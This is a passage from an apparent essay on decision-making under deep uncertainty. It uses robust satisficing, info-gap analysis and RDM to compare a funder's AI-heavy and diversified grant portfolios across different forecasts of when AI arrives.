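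For most targets, the two main portfolios can be compared without the theorem. They are worth the same only under forecasts that make the two causes equal, and both are then worth between 2.33 and 2.60. If the target is below 2.33, both portfolios exceed it under any forecast that favours the AI-heavy one, so the diversified portfolio succeeds whenever the AI-heavy one does. If the target is above 2.60, both fall short of it under any forecast that favours the diversified portfolio, so the AI-heavy portfolio succeeds whenever the diversified one does. These comparisons do not depend on a starting forecast or on the probabilities the funder gives to the possible forecasts.

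For targets between 2.33 and 2.60, the more robust portfolio can be less likely to succeed. With a target of 2.4, the diversified portfolio is more robust around Ord's forecast. But suppose the right forecast is (0.02, 0.65, 0.33), with AI very unlikely by about 2030 and quite likely by 2038. The AI-heavy portfolio is then worth 2.45 and meets the target, while the diversified one is worth 2.39 and misses it. A funder who thinks the right forecast is probably close to this one should choose the AI-heavy portfolio, even though it is less robust.

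"Success" here still refers only to expected value. The actual payoffs of both portfolios fall short of a target of 2.3 in the same case, when AI arrives after 2038 or never, so the diversified portfolio's greater robustness does not make a shortfall less likely.

### Why settle for good enough

The animal has a good reason to aim for enough food, because a shortfall kills it and extra food is worth little. Few funders are in that position. A funder with a target of 2.3 who picks the diversified portfolio gives up 1.51 in expected value if Kokotajlo's forecast is right, and the chance of success does not reflect this loss.

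Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose robust satisficing as the standard of rational choice when people cannot specify the probabilities. They argue that trying to maximise utility in such conditions may be self-deceptive. This is a reason to distrust a calculated maximum, but it does not explain why a funder should aim for a target instead. A funder could seek robustness without a target by choosing the option that is best under the widest range of forecasts.

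Mogensen and Thorstad defend the target by comparing forecasts to voters. Choosing the option that comes first under the most forecasts resembles an election in which each voter names one favourite. Such elections can go wrong when similar candidates split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the mixture and its supporters split equally between them, the tax wins with 40%. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which voters support every candidate they find acceptable. Supporters of one version of the mixture will mostly approve of the other too, so the tax no longer wins.

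This could matter to a funder, because the number of projects that AI work is divided into is largely arbitrary. If the funder listed two equally good AI projects, Ord's forecast might count as a vote for one and Kokotajlo's as a vote for the other. Each project would then tie with other causes, which get one vote from the LEAP experts' forecast. Approval voting avoids the tie. With a target of 2.3, the one-third portfolio is acceptable under all three forecasts, and spending everything on AI work is acceptable under only two.

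The argument works only if the standard of acceptability is fixed. RDM usually judges a strategy by its regret, the gap between its result and the best available one, so adding an option can change which of the others count as acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend an absolute threshold instead. Info-gap analysis already uses one, so it has an advantage over standard RDM in this respect. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that the comparison with voting may not favour satisficing, because other voting methods need no threshold and may be better.

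Their other argument for an absolute threshold is that a catastrophe is not just a large shortfall from the best available result. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. This supports a threshold for how the world turns out, but the funder's target applies to the value of its own grants. In the example, the AI-heavy portfolio does worst if AI arrives late or never, which is not the future that people worried about an AI catastrophe most want to guard against.

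### Robustness as a rule of thumb

A rule can be useful without being the correct theory of rational choice. In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, Thorstad argues that institutions can reasonably use methods for deep uncertainty as rules of thumb. Simple rules save effort and can be more accurate than complex ones, which may overfit their data. Thorstad mentions dividing money equally among the available asset types, which sometimes compares well with institutional investors' more complex strategies.

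Thorstad's main example is the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which planned London's flood defences for the next century. Walls built too low would leave historic parts of the city open to flooding, and walls built too high would waste billions of pounds. Climate models could not reliably predict local conditions so far ahead, so the planners supplemented conventional analysis with ideas from the newer methods. The funder faces a similar problem because it is considering an expensive commitment without a reliable forecast and could make a large error in either direction.

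Rules of thumb need evidence that they work, though. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the long-term results of decisions made with RDM have yet to appear, and that if people knew which procedures worked over such long periods, they would not be so uncertain. Info-gap analysis of AI spending has no track record. If the case for using it is that it is simple, an equal split is simpler and requires no forecast, target or measure of error.

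Comparisons between methods offer some indirect evidence. Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, applied info-gap analysis and RDM to the same choice among greenhouse gas emissions paths. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* gives details from a 2011 draft. The researchers compared four strategies under 2,662 combinations of assumptions, using a modified version of DICE, a model of the climate and the economy. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) also used this version in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* In it, a major Atlantic Ocean current could collapse once carbon dioxide passes an unknown threshold, and policymakers could learn about the threshold over time.

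The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. They differ in the order of their steps, how they treat gains and losses, and how they use imprecise information about probabilities. The similarity of their recommendations is mildly reassuring for a funder who must pick one of them. But both methods look for strategies that are insensitive to error, so their agreement does not show that insensitivity is the right goal.

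The draft also described both methods as ways to show trade-offs, not to rank the options strictly. Sniedovich objected that info-gap authors, including Ben-Haim and Hall, had always told readers to choose the most robust option. He added that because there were only 2,662 combinations, the researchers could have tested every strategy under all of them. He is right that the draft claims less than earlier info-gap work did, but the weaker claim is easier to defend. A funder can learn from the robustness curves without accepting that the most robust option is always the one to choose.

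### Whether an impartial funder has a target

An impartial funder seems to have no natural target. If the diversified portfolio's expected value falls from 2.4 to 2.2, the funder does a little less good, but preventing a death matters just as much below 2.3 as above it. Robustness here means still meeting a target when the forecasts are wrong, so it has no value to a funder without a target.

The law and donors do set such minimums for institutions, but an impartial funder should care about them only because falling below them would reduce the good it can do later. It can often include that loss in an ordinary expected value calculation.

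Suppose donors would leave if the portfolio's actual payoff fell below 2.0. Any portfolio with more than half its budget on AI work would then lose them if AI arrived after 2038 or never. The probability of this is about 0.51 under the equal blend. Before counting this risk, spending everything on AI work has an expected value 0.61 higher than the diversified portfolio. If the loss in value from donors leaving exceeds 0.61/0.51, or about 1.2 per unit of the present budget, the diversified portfolio has the higher expected value, and the donors' threshold justifies diversification without making robustness a goal in itself.

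A floor is more useful when the institution cannot credibly estimate the damage from falling below it. A board may be sure that it must keep a promise but have no idea how much damage breaking it would do. Thorstad notes that groups can find it hard to agree on what counts as satisfactory. A group that has already made a promise doesn't need to negotiate this.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a modest use for such a floor, in which meeting it robustly could be a necessary condition and the funder could then choose among the remaining options on other grounds. For a funder that must secure at least 2.0 whenever AI arrives, this condition again selects the diversified portfolio. Under the equal blend, meeting this requirement gives up about 0.61 in value for each unit of the budget.
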